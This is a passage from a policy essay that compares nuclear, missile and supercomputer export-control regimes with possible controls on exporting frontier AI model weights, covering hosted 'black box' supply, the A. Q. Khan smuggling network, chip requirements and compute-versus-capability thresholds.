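Governments make these promises to each other, so the promises count for more than a clause in a sales contract. Many suppliers also write the conditions into their supply agreements, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's account of itself. The group says its members have refused listed items to few parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So members mostly control exports by attaching conditions to the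 ones they approve, unlike the American rule on model weights, which has a presumption of denial.

The conditions also cover plants that the supplier never sold. If a country buys enrichment technology and uses it to build a second plant by itself, the IAEA can inspect the uranium there too, because the country's safeguards agreement covers all its nuclear material. The country also needs the original supplier's consent to sell another state a plant of the same type, derived from what it received. Plants are of the same type if they rely on the same or similar physical or chemical processes, so changing a few components doesn't remove the need for consent. An earlier version of the guidelines, circulated by the IAEA, extended safeguards directly to plants of the same type that a recipient built.

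Part 2, which covers dual-use items, also deals with copies. Under the IAEA's *NSG Part 2 Guidelines*, a government deciding on an export should consider whether weak export controls in the receiving country might let someone pass on the item or "any replica thereof".

Safeguards are the hardest of these conditions to adapt to AI. They restrain the use of technology indirectly, because inspectors track uranium and plutonium, and a plant built from copied drawings is useless without nuclear material. A model needs only chips and electricity to run. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but they could not tell from the count which model the chips were running.

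The guidelines also provide for the return of transferred and derived items if the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards and the recipient rejects other forms of verification. This would be less effective for model weights than for a centrifuge, because the recipient could return the weights and keep a copy. The developer's best remaining leverage would be the threat of withholding its next model, which might work quite well while models go out of date within months.

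### Selling a plant that the buyer can't copy

The Nuclear Suppliers Group applies special rules to uranium enrichment and to reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors usually need less than 5% and weapons about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. Secret centrifuge plants are also difficult to detect (McGoldrick, 2011, *Limiting Transfers of Enrichment and Reprocessing Technology*).

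For decades these rules did little more than urge suppliers to "exercise restraint". In 2003 governments confirmed that a smuggling network had spread enrichment technology to several countries, and President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers stop selling it to any country that did not already have it. Virtually all the other members objected, according to *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs, 2011). The United States dropped the proposal in 2008, and the members then spent almost three years negotiating a list of conditions. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines for the export of sensitive technologies* (2011) identifies the revised text as INFCIRC/254/Rev.10/Part 1.

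A buyer must now be a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, comply fully with it, and meet several other criteria on safeguards, security and export controls. An earlier draft also required suppliers to judge the stability of the region and whether the buyer had a credible reason to enrich uranium. Turkey objected to these criteria as subjective, and the members deleted them. But suppliers may still consider any relevant factor, so Hibbs expected the deletion to have no practical effect.

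The revised rules also limit the technology that suppliers should hand over with an enrichment plant. If the enrichment technology had been shown to work on a significant scale by the end of 2008, suppliers should avoid, as far as practicable, transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology". They should also seek the buyer's agreement to receive the plant "under conditions that do not permit or enable replication". People in the industry often call this "black box" supply. The buyer receives the information its regulators need and its staff need to install and run the plant safely, but not the know-how for making centrifuges.

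Suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise that nobody will use the enrichment plant, or any other plant based on the same technology, to enrich uranium above 20%. They should try to design the plant so that it can't exceed that level.

Partners in a joint enrichment company may still share the enabling technology with each other. If they develop a new process, the rule against replication takes effect for transfers of the resulting plants before anyone deploys a prototype. A similar rule for AI could let companies that train a model together share its weights with each other, but bar them from giving the weights to customers once the model is ready for use.

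Buying technology in this way can leave a country dependent on its supplier. The only commercial enrichment plant in the United States uses a European centrifuge design manufactured in the Netherlands, according to World Nuclear News' *US enrichment companies end 2025 on high note*. Hosting the plant has not given the United States its own centrifuge. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has been working on one for nearly a decade because the government wants enriched uranium free of foreign conditions for naval reactors and other defence uses.

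### Hosting a model on the same terms

An AI developer could serve foreign customers in a similar way. Suppose an American company installs its model in a data centre in India, where the company's own staff run the servers and hold the encryption keys. Customers can ask the model questions, and Indian regulators can see safety tests and technical documents, but neither group receives the weights. The model's refusal to answer dangerous requests would be a rough equivalent of the 20% limit, and customers couldn't remove it by retraining the model without the weights.

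In one respect, this arrangement gives the supplier more control than a nuclear supplier has. The operator of a centrifuge plant can keep it running after a dispute with the company that built it, at least until it needs parts. An AI developer can cut off a customer immediately, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026. This makes the control effective but also gives foreign governments a reason to want their own models.

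The comparison fails if someone gets inside. An intruder in a centrifuge hall may learn a great deal, but still has to find the right alloys, machine the parts accurately and make thousands of them work together. Replication takes years even with good information, so nuclear suppliers can tolerate imperfect secrecy. But anyone who copies a file of weights has the finished product, so the protection against copying has to work every time.

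This makes one of the group's less prominent conditions particularly important. Suppliers should satisfy themselves that a buyer protects enrichment technology at least as well as they do. For a hosted model, that standard would have to cover the data centre's owner, its maintenance staff and any local company with access to the servers. Matching the developer's security would not be enough if that security were poor.

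Whoever hosts a model would also have to guard against distillation. This risk has no nuclear equivalent, because a reactor operator can't work out how to build a centrifuge from a delivery of enriched uranium.

Despite these weaknesses, black-box supply is a better precedent for hosting model weights abroad than for handing over a copy of them. The 2025 US rule already treated the two differently, and a future rule could go further by requiring the developer to keep control of the servers as a condition of the licence.

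### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s and took centrifuge designs back to Pakistan. Hibbs notes that the designs came from enrichment programmes in the Netherlands and Germany, neither of which had exported the know-how. Stricter licensing would not have stopped Khan, because nobody applied for a licence, but better security at the contractor might have.

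Khan's network later supplied enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It had more than 50 key people in several countries, according to Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*. The network included the Tinner family, Swiss engineers who had dealt with Khan since the 1970s and later worked for the CIA.

By the time governments broke up the network in 2003 and 2004, the designs had spread widely. Police in Johannesburg found trunks full of them, along with a videotape of the inner workings of Khan's laboratory, the Los Angeles Times reported in *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*. The Swiss president told reporters that the Tinners' computer files included detailed plans for centrifuges, nuclear weapons and missiles, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. A design for a Pakistani nuclear weapon was reportedly also on computers in Bangkok and several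 other cities, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*.

Under American pressure, the Swiss government secretly ordered the destruction of about 500 gigabytes of nuclear information in some 900,000 files. A model with 250 billion weights takes up roughly the same space. But investigators had already shared evidence with other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA, and copies kept turning up in Swiss archives. Enough evidence survived for prosecutors to rebuild their case.

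Those were official copies, held by people with no wish to sell them. Nobody could be sure about the other copies. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that a senior IAEA official doubted that the Tinners were the only people with the weapon designs. Dawn, citing the *New York Times*, reported that it was unclear which of Khan's customers had received the electronic files.

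### What the designs could not do alone

Libya received centrifuge data and training from the network, but it still needed a plant. The network had to make or buy the equipment, and Albright and Rietz describe some of what that involved:

- The Tinners supplied goods and expertise in Switzerland, Turkey, Malaysia, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere.
- Gotthard Lerch, who had partners in South Africa, was responsible for making the systems that fed uranium gas into the centrifuges and drew it off.
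- The network ordered 1,500 specialised valves, each costing up to 2,000 Swiss francs with its electronic control.
- Others arranged transport and trained the Libyans.

The Tinners alone received 22.5 million Swiss francs from the network's main paymaster.

Governments could intercept this equipment. Agents acting on information from the Tinners seized Libya-bound centrifuges at an Italian shipyard, according to Urs Tinner's account in Inside Story. The seizure helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programme. But the family's technical help to Libya, including centrifuge data and training, was "all but invisible to authorities for many years", according to *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer*.

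Other cases are less encouraging than Libya. Friedrich Tinner, the father, supplied Khan with key equipment for Pakistan's programme, which built an enrichment plant and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Iran also learned to enrich uranium. It bought designs for enrichment equipment from the network, according to HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*. The suppliers had no dual-use list until 1992, so Pakistan's early purchases are not a fair test of today's controls. But the network kept operating for a decade after the list appeared, partly by using workshops in countries outside the group.

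The British letter in NonPro Archive argued that information could matter more to proliferators than equipment. Khan's career partly supports this, since he and his customers learned from the stolen designs what to buy. Buying the equipment still took years and a great deal of money, and exposed them to detection. Hardware controls continued to slow proliferators after the designs leaked, and in Libya's case the delay was long enough to prevent a weapon.

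### Could controls on chips make up for leaked weights?

Someone who steals a model's weights also needs hardware, but far less of it. At 4 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven can hold the model. A standard server has eight, which leaves some memory for the calculations.

Eight chips are about 1% of the 758 H100s at which the American rule of November 2026 starts to apply. An order for 1,500 centrifuge valves should make a supplier suspicious, but it is ordinary for a company to buy or rent one AI server.

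An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one chip about 8,000 years, or 32,000 chips about three months. Chip controls can therefore make it very hard for a country to train an advanced model. But they lose most of that effect once someone there has stolen the weights, because the thief doesn't have to repeat the training.

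Export controls on chips would still limit how widely a thief could use a stolen model. Suppose one server can handle 50 tasks at once. Running 50,000 tasks at once would take 1,000 servers with 8,000 chips, which would be hard to buy unnoticed in a country under export controls. This limit matters if the main danger is a huge automated hacking campaign or thousands of copies of a model doing research, but much less if a single working exploit or one set of instructions for a weapon could do the damage.

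## Could the missile regime's strong presumption of denial fit frontier weights?

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) expects its partners to refuse the most sensitive exports in nearly every case, whereas the nuclear suppliers mostly attach conditions to the exports they approve. Refusal is appealing for the weights of frontier models, the most capable at any given time, because a recipient's promises offer little protection once someone has copied the file.

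### What the two categories require

The strictest rules apply to Category I of the regime's Annex, which covers rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, their major subsystems, such as rocket stages, and the related software and technology. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for Transfer*, partners apply a "strong presumption to deny" these exports "regardless of their purpose". Exporting a rocket for launching weather satellites therefore faces the same presumption as exporting a ballistic missile.

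A government may still approve a Category I export on "rare occasions". The receiving government must first give a binding promise that nobody will modify or copy the item, use it for another purpose, or pass on the item or any replica or derivative of it without the exporting government's consent. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the recipient uses the item only for its stated purpose.

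Production facilities face a stricter rule. Partners will not authorise their export at all "until further notice", because a factory can turn its buyer into a new supplier. The Missile Technology Control Regime defines a production facility as equipment and specially designed software integrated into an installation for development or for one or more phases of production. Drawings and other know-how for making a large rocket count as technology, so they face the strong presumption of denial rather than the ban.

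The strong presumption of denial applies to Category I items whatever their intended use. Partners decide Category II exports case by case, but the presumption also applies to any missile or Annex item that a government judges to be intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) explains that the partners added the rule on intended use in 1992–93, after inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads for its missiles.

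### Trading payload for range

American officials chose the threshold in 1983. A specialist at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest nuclear weapon a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. The officials based the missile range on the size of the Korean peninsula, the smallest theatre in which they expected such missiles to appear. Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, gives this account in a passage reprinted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

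A rocket flies further with a lighter load, so a manufacturer could describe a powerful rocket as a long-range carrier of small payloads. Suppose a rocket weighs 1,000 kilograms empty and holds 2,000 kilograms of propellant, and its exhaust leaves at 2,200 metres per second. Ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity while the engine burns, its final speed is

v = 2,200 × ln((3,000 + payload) / (1,000 + payload))

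Its greatest range over flat ground is v²/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared.

| Payload | Final speed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 300 kg | 2,049 m/s | 428 km |
| 500 kg | 1,864 m/s | 354 km |

The rocket belongs in Category I because it can carry 500 kilograms for 354 kilometres. The manufacturer could truthfully advertise a payload of 300 kilograms and a range of 428 kilometres, which would make it look like a Category II rocket.

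Under the Annex, governments must take this trade-off into account. A US government handbook to the Annex (MTCR 2017) warns that a missile's inherent capability may differ from its manufacturer's specifications, and gives the example of a launcher sold for small satellites. Governments must also disregard operational restrictions, such as the reach of a radio link, when calculating a missile's range.

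Designers can still keep a missile just below the Category I threshold. Iran Watch lists Iran's Fateh-110 missile with a payload of about 450 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. Raising the payload to 500 kilograms would cut its range below 300 kilometres, so on these figures it stays in Category II.

### Programmes that stopped and programmes that continued

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq ended their joint Condor II missile project in 1990. Brazil stopped two missile programmes in the early 1990s, and in 1994 South Africa abandoned a ballistic missile and a related space launcher. Spector lists these, and delays to India's long-range rockets, among the successes of diplomacy based on the regime's standards. Membership in the regime was part of the incentive, because in several cases the United States refused to support an applicant until it gave up its Category I missiles.

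Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, all outside the regime, built such missiles anyway with foreign help. China pledged four times between 1992 and 2000 to halt missile exports, but Chinese firms continued to supply missile technology to all three. Iran and North Korea also worked together in secret, which export licensing could do little to stop.

It is hard to say how much the regime contributed to the successes. Spector accepts that outside events helped in virtually every case, including changes of government, the collapse of the Soviet Union and many states' desire for closer ties with the West. He argues that the regime gave diplomats a standard to press for when these events created an opening. That is plausible, but the governments that stopped often had the most to gain from good relations with the West, so comparing them with Iran or North Korea does not isolate the effect of export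 controls.

Even CSIS, which wants to end the presumption for close American allies, credits the regime with raising the cost of missile programmes, slowing them and in a few cases helping to reverse them. It disagrees with the regime's defenders mainly about whether denial still works. CSIS argues that denial worked because the United States and its allies had a clear technological lead and could concentrate on a specific problem, the spread of Soviet-designed Scud missiles. Iran and North Korea have since become suppliers themselves, including to Russia.

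This suggests that a presumption of denial for weights would be most useful while few countries can train a comparable model. Partial success would also be harder to achieve. Withholding a guidance system can delay a missile programme for years even if the buyer obtains everything else, but a country that gets a complete set of weights faces no such delay.

### How the United States loosened the rule for drones

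Large drones can exceed the Category I threshold even when they resemble light aircraft more than missiles. In March 2018 the United States proposed treating some of the slower ones as Category II. American officials discussed the idea at five meetings of technical experts and two plenaries but could not get every partner to agree, according to *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), which Ford wrote while serving as an assistant secretary of state.

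In July 2020 the United States unilaterally began treating selected drones with a maximum airspeed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* names the Predator, the Reaper and the Global Hawk as examples. Cruise missiles remained under the strong presumption of denial. A speed limit alone would not have kept them all there, since the American handbook to the Annex lists their cruising speeds as starting at about 610 kilometres per hour.

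Ford defended the change as consistent with the Guidelines. He argued that a presumption nobody can rebut would be a ban, and that partners had wrongly come to treat the strong presumption of denial as one. He is right about the wording. But the Guidelines allow exceptions on rare occasions, and deciding in advance that a whole class of drones overcomes the presumption comes close to rewriting the rule, which the United States had first asked the other partners to amend.

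President Biden's National Security Memorandum of 3 January 2025 covered missiles and space launchers as well as drones. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Introduces New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports* (2025) announces more flexible, case-by-case review for exports of certain Category I systems to selected partners with strong export controls. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the government did not release the memorandum's full text.

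The memorandum kept the ban on production facilities, though possibly in a narrower form. The White House described the excluded facilities as "complete" ones with everything needed to make a Category I system independently, whereas the Annex definition also covers an installation for a single phase of production. In *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy*, Van Diepen, a former American nonproliferation official, still reads the memorandum as reaffirming the ban, which he calls the regime's only absolute prohibition. He is more worried that other governments will claim the same national discretion to supply their own friends.

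President Trump ordered a further review of the limits on Category I exports in April 2025, according to WorldECR's *Trump orders overhaul of weapons export controls to fast-track foreign sales* (2025). On 15 September, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) reported that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers to Saudi Arabia, which is not a member of the regime.

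The motive was largely commercial. An American official wanted the United States to be "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China", according to Kuramitsu (2025), in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*. Ford had similarly complained in 2020 that the presumption gave the market to suppliers outside the regime. That argument fits China but not Turkey, which is a member.

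In 2018, Van Diepen warned that relaxing the rule for drones could make it easier to relax it later for conventionally armed missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). Biden's memorandum later extended the new flexibility to missiles. CSIS now proposes a strong presumption of *approval* for certain close allies, which would also cover help with building missile factories.

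### A two-tier rule for weights

The Annex does not cover general AI models, so governments would need to add entries for them to apply the missile regime's approach. The table outlines what those entries might contain.

| Missile regime | Possible equivalent for AI | Export policy |
|---|---|---|
| Category I: large rockets and drones | Weights of the most capable closed-weight models | Strong presumption of denial |
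| Category I: major subsystems | Unfinished versions of those models, or large parts of their weights | Strong presumption of denial |
| Category I: production know-how | Unpublished training code, methods and data for those models | Strong presumption of denial |
| Category I: production facilities | A computing cluster set up with the code and data to train such a model | No exports until further notice |
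| Category II: smaller missiles, components and materials | Weights of less capable closed-weight models, and specialised training tools | Case by case |

The top tier would have to stay small, however governments decide which models belong in it, because officials can't credibly call exceptions rare if hundreds of companies need them every month.

Unfinished models are a reasonable equivalent of rocket stages. Developers usually train a large base model first and then fine-tune it to follow instructions. A foreign laboratory that received only the base model could fine-tune it for a small fraction of the original training cost. The rule would also have to cover parts of a model, so that an exporter could not avoid the presumption by splitting the file.

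The missile regime's treatment of operational restrictions would carry over well to model weights. Governments would classify a model by what it can do without its safeguards, because a recipient could remove them by fine-tuning.

The missile regime also treats a system that contains a Category I item as Category I, unless the item cannot be separated, removed or duplicated. If frontier weights were Category I, a robot that stored them on its own computer would therefore face the strong presumption of denial, unless its hardware reliably prevented anyone from copying them. This exception would give developers a reason to build such hardware, although officials would need convincing evidence that it worked.

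The ban on production facilities is harder to apply to frontier AI. Chips, buildings and power supplies also serve ordinary data centres, so banning their export would block much of the cloud computing industry. The White House's phrase about producing a system "independently" suggests a narrower test, under which a government could refuse any package that would let the recipient train a frontier model without further help. Officials would have to consider separate deliveries together, because a company could ship the chips first and send the training code months later.

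The missile regime treats factories more strictly than rockets, and that ranking also fits weights poorly because they can be copied. The regime bans exports of rocket factories outright but only presumes against exports of rockets, which makes sense because one factory can make many rockets. But a country that receives a model's weights can make as many copies as it likes without a training cluster, which it needs only to produce a better model. If governments mainly fear misuse of today's models, they should ban the transfer of copies of the weights outright and apply the strong presumption of denial to exports that leave the weights under the developer's control.

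Two kinds of export seem suited to such exceptions. A developer could install its model on servers its own staff control in an allied country, or lend it on protected equipment to an allied government's testing institute. In both cases the receiving government would give the binding promises the MTCR requires. The promise not to replicate the item would need rewording, because running a model on several servers creates copies of its weights.

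Friendly recipients can also pass on the technology they receive. CSIS cites claims that Taiwan based its Ching Feng missile, tested in 1978, on American missile technology and designs that Israel had passed on. The January 2025 US control on model weights was more generous to allies than a strong presumption of denial would be, because it exempted allied companies that met security conditions.

### Are weights more like missiles or aircraft?

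The strongest reason to copy the missile regime is that its top tier does not depend on the buyer's stated use. The American handbook explains that space launchers and ballistic missiles differ mainly in payload and intended use, and that many launchers share components with missiles. An official reviewing a launcher application can't know what the owner will put on it in five years. Nor can an official know how a buyer will use a general model, since the same model can help with medical research and write malicious software.

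A clear definition of what is controlled can also influence countries that never agreed to it. Spector notes that the UN Security Council used the MTCR's Annex to define which missile items other countries could not supply to Iran and North Korea. An agreed description of frontier weights could be used similarly, even if only a small group wrote it. A strong presumption of denial would also protect officials from pressure to approve one reasonable-looking sale after another.

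The regime has never applied its strong presumption of denial to manned aircraft, although many of them can deliver nuclear weapons. Governments treat aircraft as ordinary military or commercial products and consider who is buying them. In 2025 the United States reinterpreted the regime's rules so that, in effect, drones are treated like manned aircraft rather than missiles. A critic could argue that general AI models already belong with aircraft, because companies use them for translation, accounting and programming, while few businesses need rockets.

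Companies that need to put satellites into orbit generally buy a launch without taking possession of the rocket. Customers can likewise use a hosted model without holding its weights, so a strong presumption against exporting weights would leave most of the commercial market unaffected. Hosted access works less well for a foreign bank or ministry that must keep its data on its own computers. It also works badly for a government that fears losing access in a dispute, as customers did during the American order of June 2026.

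The second objection is that a single leak defeats the control, because a thief needs only modest hardware to run a stolen model. Refusing exports reduces the number of sites where someone could steal the weights, but it does not protect the servers in the developer's own country. A presumption of denial would therefore achieve little unless governments also required strong security at home.

The drone record supports a third objection, that members bend the rule when it costs their own companies sales. The United States loosened the missile rule in 2020 and twice in 2025, and it is likely to be among the main exporters of frontier models. The Guidelines make the rule easy to bend, since they leave each decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government. Bending it could do more harm with AI, because a government that regrets selling 100 drones can refuse to supply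 spare parts, whereas a copied model needs no spare parts to keep working.

However, the commercial pressure may be weaker for weights than for drones. A drone manufacturer earns nothing from a foreign customer until it delivers the aircraft. The developer of a closed-weight model can charge foreign customers for access without giving them the weights, which it usually wants to keep secret from competitors. It would have little reason to lobby against a ban on transferring copies, though it would strongly oppose a rule that stopped it from serving customers from data centres abroad.

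## Should a control on weights turn on training compute or on tested capability?

The missile regime sorts rockets by payload and range. A top tier for weights would need its own control parameter. The two main candidates are training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and the model's results in tests of dangerous skills.

A good control parameter lets an exporter classify an item before shipping it and lets officials check the classification. Items above the limit should also generally be more dangerous than items below it. Developers can classify a model by its training compute fairly easily, but test results are closer to what governments worry about.

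### How Wassenaar measured computers

Wassenaar's limit on computers is the nearest precedent, because it also sets a numerical threshold for a general-purpose technology that improves every year. Until 2006, exporters calculated a machine's Composite Theoretical Performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why Wassenaar dropped this measure.

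The old formula counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones. Cheap processors had become very good at short operations, which they used for multimedia, so the formula overstated their value for scientific work by as much as a factor of two. It also did not distinguish ordinary processors from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a list of numbers and which officials considered more important for national security.

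The Bureau looked at several alternatives, from simply counting processors to including memory and the speed of internal connections. All of them raised problems of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. Wassenaar settled on Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only operations on long, "double precision" numbers. For a computer with one type of processor, the formula is

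APP = W × R

where R is the peak rate in trillions of operations per second and W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The first limit was 0.75 WT, so a vector machine reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second and an ordinary one at 2.5 trillion.

Exporters can apply this formula without testing anything, and processor manufacturers do some of the calculation for them. AMD (2026), for example, publishes APP values for its server processors.

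But the 2006 formula suits AI badly because it deliberately left out calculations with low-precision numbers, which developers mostly use to train models. The EU's newer entry for AI chips counts these calculations and adjusts for the numbers' bit length. A parameter can therefore remain exact and easy to check after it has stopped measuring the performance that matters.

### A limit that kept rising

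The table shows how the main limit changed. The earlier figures come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 rule and its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

| When | Limit |
|---|---|
| Until 1998 | 260 MTOPS |
| From 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS |
| Before the December 2002 revision | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Agreed December 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| Agreed December 2005 | 0.75 WT |
| By 2015, after increases agreed in 2009, 2011 and 2013 | 8 WT |
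| Agreed December 2015 | 12.5 WT |
| Agreed December 2016 | 16 WT |
| Agreed December 2017 | 29 WT |

The limit in MTOPS rose about 730-fold in roughly five years. The limit in weighted teraflops rose almost 39-fold in twelve years, doubling about every 2.3 years. Wassenaar revised the computer entry again in December 2021, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes*.

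The United States also set separate limits for a group of countries it trusted less, and companies could export computers below those limits without a licence. For civilian buyers in those countries, the limit rose from 7,000 to 12,300 MTOPS in August 1999 (Federal Register, 1999). By January 2001 it had reached 85,000 MTOPS, in what the Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) calls the President's sixth revision.

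The government raised these limits mainly because such computers had become widely available. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) justifies one increase by the "widespread commercial availability" of machines up to the new level. In setting the 0.75 WT limit, the government also considered Chinese clusters of ordinary processors that already ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. A 2,000 MTOPS machine could do the same weapons calculations in 2003 as in 1998, but other countries no longer needed to get one from the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* reports critics' complaints that the government's notices to Congress included too little about the security implications of the latest increases.

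A fixed limit soon covers ordinary products. When the United States adopted the limit of 29 weighted teraflops (WT) in October 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2017 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2018) estimated that the Bureau would receive 600 more licence applications a year unless the limit rose again the following year.

Changing the number was also slow. US law required the President to send Congress a report 60 days before a change, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review Requirements* (2016) explains. Wassenaar agreed to an increase in December 2009, but the report did not reach Congress until February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

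### Counting the operations used in training

The 2025 American control used the common rule of thumb of six operations for each weight and each item of training data. For a language model, an item is a token, or fragment of text. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token, so only these "active" weights count. A model with 5 × 10¹¹ active weights and 3.4 × 10¹³ training tokens therefore takes

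6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.4 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations,

just over the American threshold. The complete file might hold several trillion weights, so its size does not show which side of the line the model is on.

Developers plan these quantities before they start training, so they can classify a model before the weights exist. Officials could not check the classification from the weights file alone, because it doesn't record how many tokens the developer used. But they could compare the developer's training records with its computing bills. A run of that size occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, which would be hard to hide from an auditor.

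A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that it keeps the burden of regulation on a few large companies that can afford it.

### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

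C = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. With a threefold improvement each year, a capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. The rate is uncertain, and small differences add up quickly:

| Improvement per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
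| Fivefold | 2.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 × 10²³ |

If 10²⁶ operations was the right threshold when the American control took effect in January 2025, then at the threefold rate the right threshold in January 2027 would be about a ninth of that. A developer could then train an equally capable model in three months with about 3,500 H100s instead of 32,000, and the control would not cover it.

Wassenaar's experience with computers is therefore only partly reassuring. Governments revised the control threshold many times, but nearly always upwards, to keep pace with wider availability. A training-compute threshold that tracked the danger would have to come down each year. That would be politically harder, because each reduction would extend controls to models that companies had been free to export.

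Even at a single moment, compute is an imperfect guide to capability. The research institute Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. A compute threshold set between the two would have controlled GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

This is partly because developers have changed how they improve models. Caputo describes a move from pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, towards reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer a question. He wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. He acknowledged that experts disagreed about whether pretraining had reached its limits. His objection to compute thresholds doesn't depend on who is right, because such thresholds work poorly whenever developers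 have another good way to improve a model.

Whoever holds the weights decides how much computing power to use for each answer. They might let a model work on a software flaw for a minute or a day, or have it make a thousand attempts and keep the best. The weights and training compute are the same in every case, but the results may be very different.

Reasoning models also make training compute harder to count. Developers often train them by having them attempt problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating those attempts could count as training or as data preparation, which the American entry excluded from the total. If the attempts took as much computing as the rest of the training, counting them would double the total. Caputo notes a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, whose phrase about "cumulative compute" used for training would cover the new methods only on a very broad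 reading.

### Testing for a dangerous skill

A capability-based entry would list a model for what it can do, regardless of how its developer trained it. The ability to carry out cyberattacks is the easiest to measure, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network (a cyber range) and record how far it gets.

*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, ExploitBench, measured whether the model could exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine.

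| | Kimi K3 | Leading closed-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on the network, in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |
| Flaws that gave full control over what code runs, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average for the most capable |

An export control entry could use such a test directly, for example by covering the weights of any model that completes the 32-step attack in at least half of its attempts. The strongest closed-weight models would meet this threshold, but Kimi K3 would not. The entry would also have to specify the tools available to the model, the computing budget for each attempt and the number of attempts, much as Wassenaar's technical note for lathes specifies how many machines a manufacturer tests.

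Testing a model more times makes it less likely to be misclassified by chance. Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate and a model's true rate is 40%. The model has a 37% chance of reaching the threshold in ten attempts, but only about a 3% chance in 100. Running 100 attempts is affordable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a figure from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of about £65 for a full attempt at a similar exercise, which would put the cost of 100 attempts at about £6,500.

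Testing can also be quick. The two institutes published their preliminary assessment a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and four days before the planned release of its weights.

A threshold based on tested capability would not need adjusting every time training became more efficient. A model that can break into a company's network is equally dangerous whether it took 10²⁶ operations to train or a tenth of that. But the test would become a worse measure of that danger over time, because descriptions of the simulated network could leak into training data and real companies would fix the weaknesses the simulation copies. The NCSC found that in 18 months the best public models went from making almost no progress on a simulated attack to completing more than half of it.

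Testing whether a model can help someone build a biological or chemical weapon is much harder, because nobody can ethically ask a group of novices to try. Testers have to rely on substitutes, such as questions about laboratory problems or exercises with harmless materials.

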